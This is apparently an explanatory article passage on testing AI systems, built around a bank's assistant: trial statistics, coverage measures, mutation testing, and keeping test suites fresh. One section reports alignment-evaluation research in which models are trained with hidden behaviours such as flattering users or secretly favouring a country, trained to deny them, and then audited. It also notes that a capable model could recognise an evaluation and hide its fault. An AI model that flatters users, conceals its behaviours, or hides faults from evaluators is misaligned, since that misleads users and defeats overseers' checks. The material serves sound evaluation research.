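- **The trials have to be independent.** Fifteen replies to each of 20 prompts make 300 passes, but the limit on the share of prompts that cause trouble comes from the 20, and is about 14 per cent.
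- **The grader has to catch failures.** If a judge passes half of all wrong replies, the limit doubles to 2 per cent.
- **The system has to stay the same.** After an update, the earlier passes say little about the new version.

The same arithmetic applies to Ma and colleagues' measure of confidence. A model that gave one label 20 times in a row might still give the other label up to 14 per cent of the time.

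### Why coverage has no agreed measure

Programmers measure coverage as the share of code lines that a test suite runs, and a low figure shows that some code has no tests. The measure is useless for the model itself, because the program that runs the weights performs much the same calculations for every prompt. A single prompt such as "What is 17 × 23?" would run nearly all of that program's lines.

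Researchers have tried measuring coverage by neurons, the small units of calculation inside a model, instead of lines of code. In the simplest version, a test covers a neuron if it raises the neuron's output above a chosen threshold. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tried several such measures on five language models. The measures usually rose when the test inputs became more varied, but inputs that caused errors added only 0.32 per cent more coverage than inputs with random noise. High neuron coverage is therefore weak evidence that a suite will find errors. Customers who rent a model also can't measure its neuron coverage, because they can't see its neurons.

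In *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026) measure how many of the requirements in a code-writing prompt the tests cover. One prompt asks for a program that returns, in binary, the average of the whole numbers from *n* to *m*, or −1 if *n* is larger than *m*. Suppose the model's program omits the −1 rule. Two ordinary tests pass and run every line, so line coverage is 100 per cent. A test with *n* = 7 and *m* = 5 would reveal the fault but wouldn't increase line coverage, because the program has no line for the missing rule.

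They ask a second language model whether a test follows from the prompt, then make that model give more weight to one requirement. If this makes a "yes" more probable, they count the test as covering the requirement. Tests generated with this measure found 49 and 57 per cent of the faults on two benchmarks, compared with 18 and 24 per cent for tests generated to raise line coverage.

The bank can use a simpler version of this idea by listing the instructions in its system prompt and checking that each has at least one test. But that list doesn't cover the ways customers ask questions, which have no natural unit to count. The model may respond very differently to two prompts that differ by one word, and two prompts that look unrelated may fail for the same reason, so nobody knows in advance which prompts a single test can represent.

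For agents, Bhardwaj proposes other measures, such as the share of available tools that the tests use. Routes to an action are also worth counting. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects. In 152 of them, an agent had several routes to similar powers, so a safeguard on one route might not protect another. The projects rarely tested attacks or failures that take several steps. These findings come from reading the projects' files and are not confirmed weaknesses. Still, if the bank's assistant answers emails as well as chats, a privacy test in the chat window covers only one route.

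### Planting faults to test the suite

Mutation testing, which dates from the 1970s, measures how well a test suite detects faults. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small fault, and runs the suite on every copy. If a test that passed on the original fails on a mutant, the suite has "killed" that mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

Suppose a mutant of `multiply` adds its two numbers instead. The test with 17 and 23 kills it, because the result is 40, not 391. A test with 2 and 2 would not, because both operations give 4. Line coverage is 100 per cent in either case, so only the mutation score shows which test is better.

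In the ten agents that Xiong and colleagues examined, the average mutation score (the share of planted faults that the tests detected) was 33.6 per cent for code that depends on the model's output.

Developers who want better scores often have a language model write the tests. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) compared ten model configurations and four prompts. It found that the choice of model affected mutation scores about 3.9 times as much as the choice of prompt, but explained only about 2 per cent of the variation.

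Mutation testing also works on a product layer. The bank could plant these faults in a private copy of its assistant:

| Planted fault | Test that should start to fail |
|---|---|
| Supply last year's fee schedule, which lists $20 | Fee |
| Rename the "currency" field as "unit" in the instructions | Format |
| Delete the rule against discussing other people's accounts | Privacy |
| Add "Always give a figure" to the system prompt | Missing fact |

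If the privacy test still passes without its rule, the test may be too easy, or the model may refuse such requests anyway. Reading the model's replies to a few harder requests should show which explanation is right.

Wei, Zhang and Sun (2024), in *MILE*, planted faults in prompts that teach a task through examples. They created faulty prompts, called mutants, by mislabelling some examples, cutting others short and changing the order. Their standard score counts a mutant as killed if even one previously correct answer becomes wrong. This rule comes from ordinary software testing, and a prompt can easily meet it by chance. With 100 tests that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing, an unaltered copy would count as killed 63 per cent of the time. The bank therefore needs a null test here too, and should count a fault as detected only if it causes more failures than occur with unaltered copies.

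### Planted faults in alignment evaluations

An alignment evaluation checks whether a model has harmful or unwanted tendencies. A clean result could mean that the model has none or that the evaluation is poor at finding them. Researchers can distinguish the two by giving a model a known fault and running the evaluation on it. They can also vary the fault's strength, as Kaplan did with known shares of harmful advice, to find the weakest fault the evaluation detects.

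Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and further training made it less likely to admit the behaviour when asked. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

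The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools that read the target's internal activity did less well overall, so they have not yet replaced questioning the model.

Which method worked better depended on the fault. With chat alone, the agent identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, compared with 37 when it also had summaries of conversations generated by the auditing tool Petri. It identified excessive deference to users in 17 runs with chat alone and 41 with the summaries. A single detection rate would hide this difference, so an evaluation should report a rate for each kind of fault.

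The rates also depend on how the researchers planted the fault. The best tool succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Its advantage over ordinary chat largely disappeared on models that had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confession. Real faults don't arise in either of these ways, so a high score on planted faults doesn't guarantee a high score on real ones.

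Some planted faults may be barely present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. To qualify, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its replies to prompts that should trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B did. Only seven of the 13 qualified. If an evaluation finds nothing in one of the other six, the fault may have been planted too weakly to detect. Anyone who scores a suite this way must first confirm that each altered model misbehaves.

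A capable model could also recognise an evaluation and hide its fault, which a function like `multiply` can't do. Small altered models are poor stand-ins for such a model.

### How tests age

Unit tests go out of date when the requirements change. Known-answer tests do too, and they have two further problems.

One problem is leakage. If the bank publishes its tests, or its provider trains on customers' requests, a later model may have learned the answers and so pass the tests even if it handles similar questions badly. The bank can check for leakage by writing new tests of the same kind and difficulty and running both sets on the same day. If the model passes 98 per cent of 200 old tests but only 90 per cent of 200 new ones, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

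The other is saturation, when a model passes every test. A programmer wants every unit test to pass and keeps a test even if it has passed for ten years. The bank can keep its easy tests too, since a sudden failure would reveal serious damage. But a saturated suite can't show improvement and is insensitive to small declines. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose rapidly, which shows that a hard suite may soon become easy.

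Even sound tests can stop resembling real use. If the bank introduces instant transfers and a third of customer conversations are soon about them, a test suite written earlier will still pass without covering that third. Every few months, the bank should compare the topics in its tests with those in recent chats.

### Fresh tests and a stable baseline

Replacing tests deals with all three problems but makes drift harder to measure. With the same 400 questions in both months and 6 per cent of answers flipping by chance, the minimum detectable drift is 3.4 points. With 400 different questions each month and a pass rate of 90 per cent, it is 5.9 points, because differences in difficulty between questions no longer cancel out. The bank would need three times as many questions to bring it back to 3.4 points.

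Running both the old and new sets at the changeover avoids most of this. Suppose the old set's pass rate falls from 92 per cent in January to 90 in June. In June the bank also runs a new, harder set on the same assistant, which passes 83 per cent of it. By December the new set's pass rate is 82 per cent. Adding the changes within each set gives a fall of three points, whereas comparing January's 92 directly with December's 82 would give ten. Each replacement adds the noise of another comparison, so the bank shouldn't replace the whole set every month.

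Some tests can stay fresh without changing in difficulty. Code can pick two new two-digit numbers for the arithmetic test each day and calculate the answer. It can also put a random fee into a test copy of the schedule, so the assistant can pass only by reading the schedule. This doesn't work for the privacy test, where someone has to write each new request and check that it is about as tempting as the old one.

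Keeping the tests secret keeps the baseline stable, but when the bank rents the model, the provider receives every prompt the suite runs. The provider doesn't need to receive the answer key unless the bank uses a model judge from the same company and puts the key in the judge's prompt. Grading with the bank's own code keeps the key in-house, and a contract that forbids training on the bank's requests gives some protection.

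Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the answer key. The bank could have a second employee review the private tests, and publish tests as it retires them.
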